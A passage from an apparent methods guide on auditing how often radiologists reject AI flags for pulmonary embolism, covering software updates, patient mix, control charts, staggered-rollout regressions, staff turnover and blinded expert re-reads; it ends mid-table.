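In teaching hospitals, a resident often drafts the report and a senior radiologist signs it. If the resident rejects a flag and the senior radiologist restores the diagnosis, the signed report shows an acceptance. The rejection rate could therefore fall because seniors overrule residents more often, even if residents respond to flags as before. The auditor should calculate the main rejection rate from the signed reports and a separate one from the drafts.

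The auditor also needs a rule for partial agreement. The AI might mark a spot in the left lung while the radiologist finds a clot only in the right. A yes-or-no comparison for the whole scan, like the one in the PE study, counts this as agreement, although the radiologist has rejected the flagged finding. Luis and colleagues did the opposite for chest X-rays and let readers accept the AI's output only if they agreed with every finding, so an AI that lists more findings is likely to collect more rejections. Reports that say a small clot "cannot be excluded" need a rule as well. The auditor should choose these rules before looking at the trend, then check whether other reasonable rules would change it.

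Some flags arrive too late to influence the decision. In the PE study, the median radiologist had already opened 99.7% of cases when the alert appeared, and some radiologists had probably formed a view by then. Flags that appear after the radiologist signs the report belong in a separate count, because nobody could have accepted or rejected them. If the AI becomes faster, more flags will arrive in time to affect the reading, and agreement may rise without any change in trust.

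### Changes in the AI

An AI update that removes false flags lowers the rejection rate. Raising the threshold for flagging also lowers it, because the AI drops its least certain flags, which are often the ones clinicians reject. An auditor who doesn't know about such a change may attribute the lower rate to learning or automation bias.

Products can change substantially while keeping the same name. In July 2024 the FDA cleared a new version of BriefCase-Triage, which flags suspected PE. The developer, Aidoc, had trained it on more data and tested it at additional thresholds. Its average time to notification was 26 seconds, down from 78 for the earlier version.

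Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not name the product they studied or report a history of its versions or thresholds. They say that the interface improved and that "the core functionality remained consistent", but this could be true even if the developer had retrained the AI or moved the threshold. A more accurate AI could therefore explain at least part of the fall in rejections.

In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a tuberculosis AI on X-rays of the same 2,708 people in Vietnam. The median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one. With the flagging threshold left at 0.217, false flags rose from 1,315 to 1,868. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought them down to 1,380. In a clinic that installed the update and corrected the threshold a year later,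 rejections would probably rise and then fall, even if clinicians never changed how they judged an X-ray.

An update that improves the AI's overall accuracy can still produce more false flags. Vasilev and colleagues tested each major version on the same 100 mammograms. From one version to the next, the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy across all thresholds, rose from 0.91 to 0.94. But specificity fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and the share of flags that were false rose from 14% to 19%.

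That version went live in the fifteenth month of monitoring, when a new expert also took over the routine review of the AI's output. The review scores then dipped. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to the change of expert, though the extra false flags might have contributed. To avoid such coincidences, *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends locking the version in use and evaluating a new one in the background before anyone relies on it.

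Missing AI output can also change which flags clinicians see. If the AI stops processing blurred or unusual scans, some of the most doubtful flags disappear and the rejection rate falls. The amount of missing output varies widely:

- In Salzburg, the AI failed to process 13 of 59 scans in the first audit that Abed and colleagues carried out and 6 of 46 in the second.
- *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports that the AI did not analyse 21.3% of eligible scans.
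- At Mayo Clinic, one algorithm often failed on images from new CT scanners because they were too large or the slices too thin. The team then stopped sending it such images.

In the PE study, AI output was available for 85.6% of the scans made after the AI arrived. Radiologists may have seen flags on some of the remaining scans that the data set doesn't include. As an extreme case, suppose the AI flagged those scans at the usual rate and radiologists rejected all of those flags. The second-year rejection rate would then be about 25% instead of 12%, still below the first year's 30%. But this assumes the same share of output was missing every year, so the auditor should calculate the share for each period and look at which kinds of scan lack output.

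### Re-running one version over every period

Researchers can check the AI most directly by running one version, with a fixed threshold, on the stored images from every period. Any change in its output between periods must then come from the patients or the images. Comparing this output with the AI's original output for the same images shows how much the AI changed.

The auditor can then recalculate the rejection rate using only flags that the chosen version would also have raised. Suppose clinicians rejected 300 of 1,000 flags (30%) in the first year and 12% of flags in a later year. The auditor runs the later version on the first year's flagged scans, and it flags only 800 of them. Clinicians had rejected 160 of the 200 flags it doesn't raise, which leaves 140 rejections among 800 flags, or 17.5%. About 12.5 points of the 18-point fall would come from the AI no longer raising those flags,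 and 5.5 points would still need an explanation.

If the later version also raises flags that the old one would have missed, the auditor needs to run both versions and compare only the flags they share. If only the re-run flags a scan, that scan can't count as a rejection, because the clinician never saw the flag.

The update may still explain part of the remaining 5.5 points, since clinicians who see fewer false flags have good reason to trust the rest. The old version may be unavailable, especially if the developer runs the software on its own servers. AHRQ advises hospitals to ask about model updates when choosing a product, which is also the time to ask for access to old versions.

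Re-running the AI on old scans can overstate its accuracy if the developer used those scans for training. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, researchers re-analysed the saved scans of their first 110 patients after a software update. The manufacturer had improved the software partly with data from the same hospital. The new version also separated lumps that the old one had merged, which raised the count from 176 to 194. An auditor who counts flags by finding rather than by patient would have to account for this change.

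### Changes in the patients

If more of the scanned patients have clots, a larger share of flags is true, so clinicians reject a smaller share. Suppose an AI has 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and radiologists always reject 90% of false flags and 5% of true ones. They reject 29% of flags when 10% of patients have a clot, and 22% when 15% do. An auditor might mistake this drop for growing trust in the AI.

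About a third of patients would need to have a clot for the rate to fall to 12% in this example. In the PE study, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 7% to 14% of scans each month, so a change in prevalence alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Referral patterns can also affect the rejection rate. Emergency departments might send patients with larger, more obvious clots, or scan many people at low risk. To remove the effect of a changing patient mix, the auditor calculates the rejection rate within each patient group, then averages those rates using the same group proportions for every period. In this invented example, the raw rate falls by the 18 points given earlier.

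| | First year: share of flags | First year: rejected | Later: share of flags | Later: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 50% | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| Other | 50% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| All flags | 100% | 30% | 100% | 12% |
| Reweighted to equal shares | 100% | 30% | 100% | 20% |

With the mix of flags held fixed, the rejection rate falls by only 10 points. The other 8 points come from the growing share of emergency flags, which clinicians were less likely to reject in both periods.

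In the PE study, emergency scans rose from 56% of all scans before the AI was deployed to 75% afterward. But radiologists rejected 15.9% of flags on emergency scans and 17.2% on others, and the difference was not statistically significant. At those rates, even a complete switch from other scans to emergency scans would lower the overall rejection rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also plotted emergency scans separately and found the same steep fall in rejections.

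So the growing share of emergency scans explains little of the change. The emergency patients may still have changed, for instance if doctors began to order scans for different symptoms. A stricter test would group flags by the size and position of the marked spot, or by the score from a frozen version of the AI. The auditor should not group them by the diagnosis in the signed report, because that is the decision under study.

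COVID-19 complicates the comparison. The three sites that produced three-quarters of the scans adopted the AI in August and September 2019, so their first year included the start of the pandemic, when scan numbers dropped. The disease can cause both clots and lung damage that makes scans harder to read, so it could have moved the first-year rejection rate in either direction. Repeating the comparison without the most disrupted months would show how much they affect the result.

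The overall diagnosis rate is another check. If the AI flags a steady share of scans, the fall in rejections should add about 2 diagnoses per 100 scans, as calculated earlier. If the overall diagnosis rate and diagnoses on unflagged scans both stay flat, the AI must be flagging fewer scans, either because it raises fewer false flags or because fewer patients have clots.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the monthly diagnosis rate, but that rate varies enough to hide a 2-point rise. Yearly figures for diagnoses and flags would probably show such a rise.

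### Changes in working conditions and reports

During the PE study, the developer integrated the AI more deeply with the radiologists' queue and image viewer. A radiologist who can go straight from the alert to the right image may confirm more real clots, or may look at less of the scan. Either would lower the rejection rate, and an auditor could mistake the drop for the effect of experience. An interface change should affect both new and experienced users from the day of its release, so the auditor should look for a sudden change in the rejection rate at each release date.

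A heavy workload may lower the rejection rate if radiologists don't have time to investigate doubtful flags. That would look like habituation, but it should reverse when the workload falls. Each radiologist read an average of 5.3 PE scans a month before the AI was introduced and 10.4 after, though these scans are only a small part of most radiologists' work. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, but these differences could be due to chance. A better test would compare rejection rates by how many scans of all kinds the radiologist had read in the preceding hours.

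Policies and fear of liability can also lower the rate, for example, if a department requires a second opinion before anyone contradicts the AI. The auditor should collect dated policies, training materials and records of lawsuits or serious missed diagnoses, and compare the dates with the trend. A general fear of missing clots should also increase diagnoses on unflagged scans, but these did not increase in the PE study. A rule that applies only to AI flags would not affect those scans.

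The measured rejection rate can fall even when clinicians' decisions have not changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used text-processing software to extract diagnoses from reports. Suppose radiologists reject 12% of flags every year, but such software at first misreads as negative 10% of the reports that confirm a flag. The measured rate would then be about 21%. If a new report template cuts these errors to 2%, the measured rate falls to about 14%. The auditor should run one version of the extraction software on all the reports and have someone read a random sample from each year without knowing the AI's answer.

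### Watching the rate with control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time with limits that show how much variation to expect by chance. Mayo Clinic uses these charts to track how many times each algorithm runs per week, with limits based on earlier years. One algorithm's weekly count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the images, so the system no longer sent them to the AI. A hospital that watched only the rejection rate might not notice such a failure.

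A *CUSUM* chart is more sensitive to gradual changes in the rejection rate. It plots a running sum of deviations from the expected rate. If the expected rate is 30%, each rejection adds 0.7 to the sum and each acceptance subtracts 0.3. The sum stays near zero while the rate is 30%. If the rate drops to 12%, the sum falls by an average of 0.18 per flag, or 18 over 100 flags. Chance variation over 100 flags has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a drop of this size soon stands out. Analysts can then compare the date when the line starts to slope downwards with the dates of software updates and policy changes.

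In a risk-adjusted CUSUM, the expected rate varies from case to case. Luis and colleagues used this method to monitor two chest X-ray AIs at one site, adjusting for each patient's age and sex. They set the limits by simulation so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The charts signalled changes in four findings, although neither developer had updated its software. With so many charts, some of these signals may have been false alarms.

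Luis and colleagues also tested whether readers came to agree with the AI more often. Four readers at each of two sites accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 stored X-rays, spread over ten sessions in three months. At the first site, agreement started at 72% and did not rise. At the second, it rose from about 70% to just over 80%, a statistically significant increase.

No reader crossed the CUSUM limits at either site. This is consistent with the increase at the second site, because a gradual rise of that size adds only about 12 acceptances per reader over 180 cases, and chance variation has a standard deviation of about 6. One reader there moved close to the upper limit, while another agreed with the AI less over time.

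The fixed software and common set of X-rays rule out an AI update or a change in patient population as the cause, although some sessions may have had easier cases. Working conditions may explain why the sites differed. The readers at the first site were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted it around clinical duties and on-call work. Luis and colleagues suggest in their abstract that automation bias was developing at the second site, but they acknowledge in the paper that they cannot distinguish it from well-founded trust because they did not establish which AI outputs were right.

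## Comparing sites and clinicians by time since rollout

If clinicians at a single hospital reject fewer flags after two years with the AI, even complete records from that hospital can't establish whether the cause is their experience with the AI or something else that changed over the same period.

An auditor can measure time in three ways. The calendar date tracks events that reach every site at once, such as a pandemic or a software update. Time since rollout, counted from the day the AI goes live at a site, tracks whatever builds up in a department through use, including habits that colleagues pick up from each other. The number of flags a clinician has seen tracks personal experience, which builds up at very different rates for different clinicians. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that after the AI arrived, a radiologist at the 95th percentile read about 30 PE scans a month,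 while one at the 5th percentile read one. If the AI flagged their scans at the usual rate, the first would see about 39 flags a year and the second about one.

Within one site, calendar date and time since rollout advance together. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) points out that a staggered rollout, in which sites start at different dates, separates them. Suppose clinicians at site A reject 30% of flags when they start using the AI in 2019 and 12% in 2021, while clinicians at site B reject 20% when they start in 2021. If the sites are otherwise alike, the 8-point gap in 2021 is the effect of A's two extra years with the AI. The rejection rate among new users fell from 30% in 2019 to 20% in 2021, so the other 10 points of A's fall are due to changes over that period other than experience with the AI.

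Wang and Baiocchi define their habituation effect by the same comparison, between people who have had the AI for every earlier decision and people seeing its output for the first time.

### The event-study regression

Sites are rarely alike, and an audit may cover more than two. The usual tool is an *event-study regression*, which lines up sites by the time since each one started. For the rejection rate, it is

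R_st = α_s + β_t + Σ_h τ_h × 1[t − E_s = h] + ε_st

R_st is the rejection rate at site s in year t, and E_s is the year the AI went live there. α_s is the site's lasting tendency to reject flags, β_t is whatever all sites have in common in year t, and ε_st is chance variation. The expression 1[t − E_s = h] equals 1 if the site has had the AI for h years and 0 otherwise, so τ_h is the exposure effect after h years, relative to the first year (τ_0 = 0).

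If the auditor assumes that sites A and B have the same α, the regression gives τ_2 = −8, as before. Without that assumption, the regression can't determine τ_2, because B's clinicians might always have rejected more or fewer flags than A's.

### Why straight-line trends cannot be told apart

Suppose site A's rate fell by 9 points a year, from 30% to 21% to 12%. Each row of the table would then fit both sites' figures exactly.

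| Assumption | Change per year since rollout | Change per calendar year | Lasting difference at site B | Prediction for site B in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites are alike | −4 | −5 | 0 | 11% |
| No calendar trend | −9 | 0 | −10 | 11% |
| No exposure effect | 0 | −9 | +8 | 11% |

Another year of data from site B would not help, because all three rows predict the same rate. Adding more sites would not help either if their trends are straight lines. For any number κ, the auditor can add κ × h to every τ_h, subtract κ × t from every β_t and add κ × E_s to every α_s. These changes cancel because h = t − E_s, so the regression fits exactly as well as before. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess prove a version of this in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) for event studies in which every unit eventually starts treatment and the regression has a separate term for nearly every period before and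 after the start.

Demographers have long known this difficulty as the age-period-cohort problem. A person's age is the current year minus their birth year, just as time since rollout is the current year minus the rollout year. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives an example from American politics. A steady national drift towards the Democrats could exactly cancel out two opposite trends, in which people become more Republican as they age and each generation is more Republican than the last. Analysts can't tell from the data whether all three trends exist or none does. Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge of the subject, such as a good reason to think that the national trend is close to zero.

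Bends in the trends are easier to attribute. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) credits Holford with showing in 1983 that departures from a straight line can be estimated without extra assumptions. If rejections fall steeply for the first two years after rollout and then level off at every site, regardless of the year it started, the bend reflects time since rollout. A pandemic or a software update would bend every site's line in the same calendar year.

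An auditor who assumes that the exposure effect stops growing no longer has to assume that the two sites started out alike. Suppose site A stays at 12% from 2021 to 2023 while site B falls from 20% to 12%. If two years is long enough for clinicians to finish adapting, A's steady rate shows that calendar time had no effect over that period, so B's 8-point fall must come from exposure. If exposure had the same effect at A, it explains 8 of A's 18 points. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, include a model with this kind of plateau, which they use to get more precise estimates.

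Sometimes the auditor can defend only the direction of a trend, which still narrows the range. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) uses this approach, with earlier research supplying the direction of each trend. In the straight-line example, the data fix two sums:

- exposure trend + calendar trend = −9 points a year, the fall within each site
- calendar trend + rollout-year trend = −5 points a year, the fall in the starting rate between sites that began in 2019 and 2021

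If neither exposure nor the calendar raised rejections, exposure could account for anything from 0 to 9 points a year. If the auditor also has evidence that the later sites were no more inclined to reject flags than the early ones, the calendar can account for at most 5 points a year. Exposure then accounts for at least 4 points a year, or at least 8 of site A's 18 points.

### Creating a baseline from before the rollout

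Economists usually avoid much of this trouble by observing every site before it starts. They compare the change at a site that has started with the change at a site that has not, a method called *difference-in-differences*. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) notes that nobody can estimate the effect on a group treated from the first period, because that group has no earlier period for comparison.

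At every site in an audit of rejection rates, clinicians see no flags before the rollout and so cannot reject any. The auditor can create a baseline by running the AI in silent mode before launch, or by running it later on stored scans. The auditor then calculates a would-be rejection rate, which is how often clinicians reported no clot on scans the AI would have flagged. The PE study includes 54,150 scans from before the AI arrived, and the AI would have flagged about 5,800 of them at its usual rate.

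If calendar trends and lasting site differences affect readings with and without flags equally, each explanation in the straight-line table predicts a different pattern in this baseline. If the sites are alike, site B's would-be rejection rate should match A's in 2018 and then fall by 5 points a year until B gets the AI. If there is no calendar trend, B's rate should start 10 points below A's and stay flat. If there is no exposure effect, it should start 8 points above A's and fall by 9 points a year.

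The baseline also gives a direct estimate of the exposure effect. Suppose the would-be rejection rate in 2018 is 40% at A and 45% at B. B's clinicians reported no clot on 5 points more of these scans before either site had the AI, so the 8-point gap in 2021 overstates the effect of exposure:

(12 − 20) − (40 − 45) = −3 points

This calculation does not require a site that is still without the AI in 2021. Borusyak and colleagues point out that the difference between two sites' effects can be measurable even when neither effect is on its own. But the auditor must still assume that the gap between the sites would have stayed at 5 points without the AI, and that clinicians at A and B would respond to their first flags in the same way.

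A would-be rejection differs from a real one because the clinician saw no alert to disagree with. If clinicians missed or dismissed 40% of the would-be flags before rollout and rejected 30% of flags in the first year after it, the 10-point drop is what Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. The later fall from 30% to 12% might be the exposure effect. The baseline also can't be used to detect a calendar change that affects only responses to alerts, such as a new rule against contradicting the AI without a second opinion.

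### Staggered rollouts and forbidden comparisons

If the AI's effect grows with time, an auditor who has a baseline can still get a badly wrong estimate from a simpler regression with one effect for each site, one for each year and a single term for whether the AI is on. In the invented example below, only the clinicians' response to the AI changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
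| Site A, AI on from year 2 | 40% (silent) | 30% | 12% |
| Site B, AI on from year 3 | 40% (silent) | 40% (silent) | 30% |

The AI lowers rejections by 10 points in a site's first year and 28 points in its second. The average reduction over the three site-years with the AI on is 16 points, but the simple regression estimates a reduction of 1 point.

The error comes from what Borusyak and colleagues call "forbidden comparisons". In year 3, the regression compares site B with site A, as if A's rate showed what would have happened at B without the AI. But A's rate is falling because of the AI. Borusyak and colleagues show that the estimate for this layout is A's first-year effect, plus half of B's first-year effect, minus half of A's second-year effect, or −10 − 5 + 14 = −1. If A's second-year effect had been a drop of more than 30 points, the estimate would have been positive, wrongly suggesting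 that the AI raised the rejection rate.

The event-study regression avoids this error by giving each year since rollout its own term, but it assumes that every site follows the same curve. *Estimating dynamic treatment effects in event studies with heterogeneous treatment effects* (Sun and Abraham, 2021) shows that when sites respond differently, effects from other years can contaminate the estimate for a given year. This contamination can make sites seem to have been on different paths before the rollout when they were not.

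Researchers have developed several ways around the problem:

- Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group of sites that started together, in each period. They compare the group's change since just before its rollout with the change at sites that never start or have not started yet. They can then average these effects by length of exposure or by calendar date.
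- Sun and Abraham's method also estimates an effect for each group and each length of exposure. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) describes how it does this in one regression and then takes a weighted average across groups.
- Borusyak and colleagues fit the site and calendar effects using only observations from before each site's rollout. They use these to predict what each site's rate would have been without the AI, and subtract the prediction from the actual rate.

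In the small example, all three methods can recover the 10-point effect at site A in year 2, because site B does not have the AI yet. None can estimate an effect in year 3 without further assumptions, because no site without the AI remains to show how rejection rates would have changed over time anyway.

The methods also differ in precision. When Borusyak and colleagues re-analysed the effect of US tax rebates on spending, Sun and Abraham's method gave confidence intervals 2 to 3.5 times as long as those from their own method. Older regressions remain common even among economists who know their faults. *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands* (2026) surveyed recent articles that cite at least one of the main papers on these problems. Of the 60 event studies among them, 47 still reported a conventional version.

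Medical statisticians met the same problem in *stepped-wedge trials*, where groups such as hospitals start a treatment at staggered, randomly chosen dates. The usual model assumes a constant effect, and Kenny and colleagues derive the weight it gives to each length of exposure when that assumption is wrong. For a trial with four groups and five time points, where lasting differences between hospitals make up half the variation in their average results, the formula gives weights of 0.9, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.15 to the four successive periods of exposure. If the AI lowered rejections by 10 points in the first period and 28 in each of the next three, the average effect would be −23.5 points, but the model would estimate −11.8.

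Their alternative, the *exposure time indicator model*, estimates a separate effect for each length of exposure. In simulations it was essentially unbiased, though generally less precise than models that assume a shape for the curve. It assumes that the curve has the same shape and height at every site, but Kenny and colleagues show how to let the height vary. They also advise that it can be worth collecting data after the last site has started, because otherwise only one group of sites has data on the longest exposure.

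### The PE study on its own clock

The PE study's rollout was staggered, but unevenly.

| AI rollout | Sites | Scans, 2012–2024 | Share of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2019 | 1, 2, 3 | 87,580 | 75% |
| July 2020 | 7 | 2,625 | 2% |
| November 2020 | 4, 6 | 16,353 | 14% |
| July 2021 | 8 | 200 | 0.2% |
| July 2022 | 5 | 10,305 | 9% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plot the fall from 30% to 12% against time since the first rollout in 2019 for every site, rather than time since each site's own rollout. At the two-year mark, in August 2021, the three original sites had used the AI for two years, site 7 for about 13 months, and sites 4 and 6 for nine months. The graph is therefore closer to a calendar trend than to a record of how clinicians change over their first two years with the AI.

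The headline figures come from a black line that shows a simple average for each period. If this is an average of the site lines, site 7 counts as much as site 1, which produced 18 times as many scans. The line would also move whenever a new site joined with a different rate, even if no clinician changed. But new sites cannot explain the whole fall. With six sites in the average, a 12% rate means the three original sites averaged at most 24%, even if the others rejected nothing. The original sites' average must therefore have fallen by at least 6 points.

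The graph also has a coloured line for each site except site 8, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues left out because it had so few scans. An auditor with the underlying data could plot each line from the site's own rollout date and weight it by the number of flags. If exposure explains the fall, sites 4, 5 and 6 should start near 30% and take about two years to come down. If something that changed everywhere is the cause, they should start close to the rate the older sites had reached by then.

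The silent baseline would help most in the first 15 months, when several sites were still waiting for the AI. From late November 2020, only sites 5 and 8 were still waiting, and site 8 has almost no scans. Site 5 averaged roughly 840 scans and 90 would-be flags a year over the study. At a rate of 30%, the margin of error on 90 flags is about 9 percentage points either way. Most of the evidence on changes over calendar time during the original sites' second year would therefore come from a small number of scans at one site.

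After July 2022, every site had the AI. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that analysts then have no untreated observations for estimating calendar effects. Borusyak and colleagues prove that the gap between the first and last rollouts limits how long after rollout analysts can estimate effects without assuming that sites respond alike. In the PE study, that gap is just under three years. The data go up to five years after the first rollout, so any estimate for the later years depends on such assumptions.

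The order of the rollout could also distort the comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna warn that those who expect to benefit most may choose to start first. The PE study's three largest sites started first, and they may have had more specialised radiologists or different patients from later sites.

### When clinicians bring experience with them

A new site may have experienced users from the first day. The reader counts for the eight sites add up to 777, but the study has only 388 individual radiologists, so each appears at two sites on average. The counts cover 2012 to 2024 and don't show who had used the AI before a particular rollout. Some radiologists at the later sites probably had.

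When some clinicians at a new site have already used the AI elsewhere, an effect of experience can look like an effect of calendar time. Suppose site A's rejection rate fell from 30% at rollout in 2019 to 12% in 2021, when site B began using the AI. Half of site B's flags go to radiologists who already used the AI at site A and reject 12%, and the other half go to newcomers, who reject 28%. Site B therefore starts at 20%, and comparing the two sites' starting rates would attribute 10 of site A's 18-point drop to calendar time. Among newcomers alone, the rate fell only from 30% in 2019 to 28% in 2021, so calendar time accounts for 2 points and experience for 16.

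Clinicians who have used the AI elsewhere can also distort the silent baseline at a site still awaiting rollout, if that experience has changed how they read scans without it. The auditor should therefore count the flags each clinician has seen across all sites, and repeat the analysis using only clinicians who were new to the AI at each rollout.

Published figures from the PE study allow a rough check on whether personal experience explains the fall. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divide 169 radiologists into four groups by the number of scans they read with the AI. The 42 busiest saw about 105 flags each, if the AI flagged their scans at the usual rate, and rejected 16.3% on average. The 41 in the second-lowest group rejected fewer, 14.7%, although they saw only about four flags each and so were close to beginners throughout.

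If every new user began by rejecting 30% of flags and changed only after seeing many more flags, the low-volume group should have stayed near 30%. Its average is based on about 170 flags and could easily be off by 8 points, but probably not by 15. This suggests the number of PE flags a radiologist has personally signed off is not the main cause. Radiologists might have learned from colleagues, seen flags as trainees or used similar AI at other hospitals. A change in the AI or in the patients could also have lowered the rate for both beginners and experienced users.

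### Separating changed behaviour from changed staff

A department's rejection rate can fall because sceptical clinicians leave and more accepting ones replace them. The following invented example uses the same 18-point fall.

| | First year: share of flags | First year: rejected | Later: share of flags | Later: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed throughout | 50% | 24% | 50% | 16% |
| Left | 50% | 36% | – | – |
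| Joined | – | – | 50% | 8% |
| All clinicians | 100% | 30% | 100% | 12% |

The rejection rate fell by 8 percentage points among the clinicians who stayed. Since they handle half the flags, their change accounts for 4 points of the overall 18-point drop, and the change in staff accounts for the other 14.

Turnover in the PE study was large enough to matter. Of the 389 radiologists, 309 signed scans before the AI arrived and 187 afterwards, so 107 did both and 80 signed scans only afterwards. Radiologists in the AI period were active for an average of 1.7 years, counting only months in which they read a PE scan, so many of them can't have worked through the whole two-year fall.

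The auditor can separate the two causes by adding a *clinician fixed effect* to the regression, which gives each clinician their own baseline. The exposure estimate then comes from changes within individual clinicians, so replacing a sceptic with an enthusiast no longer affects it. In the invented example, this comparison would show a fall of 8 points.

But fixed effects again make experience hard to separate from calendar time, because a clinician who started using the AI in 2019 gains one year of experience with each calendar year. The auditor needs clinicians who started at different times, and new hires at experienced sites are especially useful. A radiologist who joins site 1 in 2022 without having used the AI enters a department with three years' experience of it, and reads the same kinds of scan with the same software as longer-serving colleagues.

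If new hires reject about 30% of flags at first and gradually reject fewer over the next two years, personal experience is the likely cause. If they reject 12% from the start, the cause is more likely to be the software, the patients, the department's customs or the kind of person it now hires. The auditor should ask new hires about AI they have used elsewhere, because a recent trainee may have seen hundreds of flags before signing a first report.

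The auditor can also compare radiologists with different workloads. A year after two radiologists start at the same site on the same day, one may have seen 39 flags and the other only one. If personal experience matters, the busier radiologist's rejection rate should fall faster. Fixed effects account for any lasting difference between the two, but a rate based on one flag a year is too noisy to use alone, so the auditor has to pool many radiologists who see so few.

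### How the spread across radiologists changed

An average also may not show whether everyone changed or only a few people did. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rank radiologists by rejection rate in each year, again counting from 2019. The 95th percentile was about 65% of flags at the start, 30% by year two and 50% by year five. The median fell steadily from about 20% to zero, and the 25th percentile was zero throughout.

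The researchers suggest that the rebound among the most sceptical radiologists may mean they deferred too much to the AI for a time, then returned to independent judgement. But the percentile lines don't track individuals. The radiologist at the 95th percentile in year five may be a different person from the one in year two, perhaps someone who wasn't working there then.

Chance alone could produce much of the spread in rejection rates among radiologists. If every radiologist had the same 12% probability of rejecting any flag and saw four flags a year, about 60% of them would reject none, so the median rejection rate would be zero. About 7% would reject at least two, which would put the 95th percentile at 50%. The study reports the same median and 95th percentile for year five.

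If each radiologist saw 20 flags instead of four, the 95th percentile would be 25%. The rebound from 30% to 50% could therefore occur just because more radiologists saw only a few flags in the later years. The 85 radiologists in the study with the lowest volumes read a total of 1,920 scans with the AI, or enough for about two flags each over the entire period.

The auditor should report how many flags each radiologist's rate is based on and check how much the rates would vary by chance alone. A model with *random effects* can then estimate the real differences between radiologists by pulling rates based on few flags towards the average. The auditor can also follow the busiest radiologists individually from year to year. If the same people rejected 65%, then 30%, then 50% of a large number of flags, the rebound would be much more convincing.

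Even with a well-measured exposure effect, the auditor can't tell whether clinicians learned or became biased, because both hospitals in the opening example would show the same 18-point fall after rollout. If the auditor knows which flags were true, they can distinguish learning from bias by running the same regression twice, replacing R first with the wrong rejection rate and then with the correct rejection rate.

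## Finding out which flags were right

To calculate the wrong and correct rejection rates, the auditor needs a verdict on each flag that is independent of both the AI and the clinician who responded to it. The signed report already gives a verdict on every scan, but the radiologist who signed it had usually seen the flag.

### Why the signed report cannot serve as truth

If the auditor treats the report as truth, every accepted flag counts as true and every rejected flag as false. The wrong rejection rate is then always zero, the correct rejection rate is always 100%, and the PPV is 1 − R. In the PE study, this apparent PPV would rise from 70% to 88% as rejections fell from 30% to 12%. The over-trusting clinicians in the earlier example would produce the same rise by deferring more to the AI, even though its real PPV stayed at 90% and they accepted 70 false flags per 1,000 instead of 10.

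Radiology reports are still a common standard for judging AI results because using them takes so little effort. Hospitals send AI results and radiology reports to Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry uses them as a "surrogate ground truth". This can show that agreement between radiologists and the AI has changed, but not which of them was right. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations monitor AI, warns that surrogate labels may be wrong, and that a clinical AI's recommendation can alter the outcome that people later use to judge it.

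Some researchers re-read only the scans on which the AI and the report disagree. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, the AI flagged 27 of 1,534 heart scans, and the reports mentioned a clot in 10 of those. The researchers re-read the other 17, confirmed a clot in 12, and counted the 10 agreed cases as true. This shortcut is reasonable if the radiologists never saw the AI's output, because the two verdicts are then independent. If they did see the flags, the shortcut misses the false flags they accepted, which are the errors that matter most in an audit of automation bias. The Northwell review has the same limit. It showed what share of rejections were right, but nobody checked the accepted flags, so it can't give the correct rejection rate.

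Without any prompting, radiologists also diagnose clots that aren't there. In *Overdiagnosis of pulmonary embolism by pulmonary CT angiography* (2015), three experienced chest radiologists re-read 174 scans that colleagues at a university hospital had reported as positive. All three judged 45 of them (25.9%) to be negative. Because they re-read only scans reported as positive, the experts could have guessed the original verdict, which may have made them look harder for mistakes. A better design would hide the original verdict from the experts.

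### A blinded re-read

In a blinded re-read, experts examine old scans without knowing what the AI or the original radiologist concluded. The auditor can organise it as follows:

1. Divide the flags from each period into accepted and rejected ones, and draw a random sample from each group. Record how many flags each group contained.
2. Mix in some unflagged scans. Experts who knew that every scan had a flag would expect to find clots.
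3. Remove the AI's answer, the heat map, the original report, any later scans and the date. Shuffle the periods together, so that an expert who becomes stricter over the weeks judges all periods equally strictly on average.
4. Have two experts read each scan separately. Neither should have signed any of the original reports. They record whether a clot is present, absent or uncertain, and the size and position of anything they find.
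5. Give the scans on which they disagree to a third expert, who is also blinded.
6. Show the experts some scans twice without telling them, to measure how consistent they are.
7. Weight the results so that they represent all the flags in each period.

Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, used the core of this design to test an AI at a large NHS trust. From 5,042 patients, they took 200 scans, made up of those the AI had flagged and a random selection of those it hadn't. Two radiologists reviewed the scans blindly and independently, and a third settled disagreements. An audit of rejections differs mainly in that it samples by period and by the original radiologist's decision.

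The weighting in the last step matters a lot. Suppose the auditor re-reads 100 accepted and 100 rejected flags from the later period of the over-trust case.

| | Flags in the period | Re-read | Found to be false | Flags each one represents | Estimated false flags |
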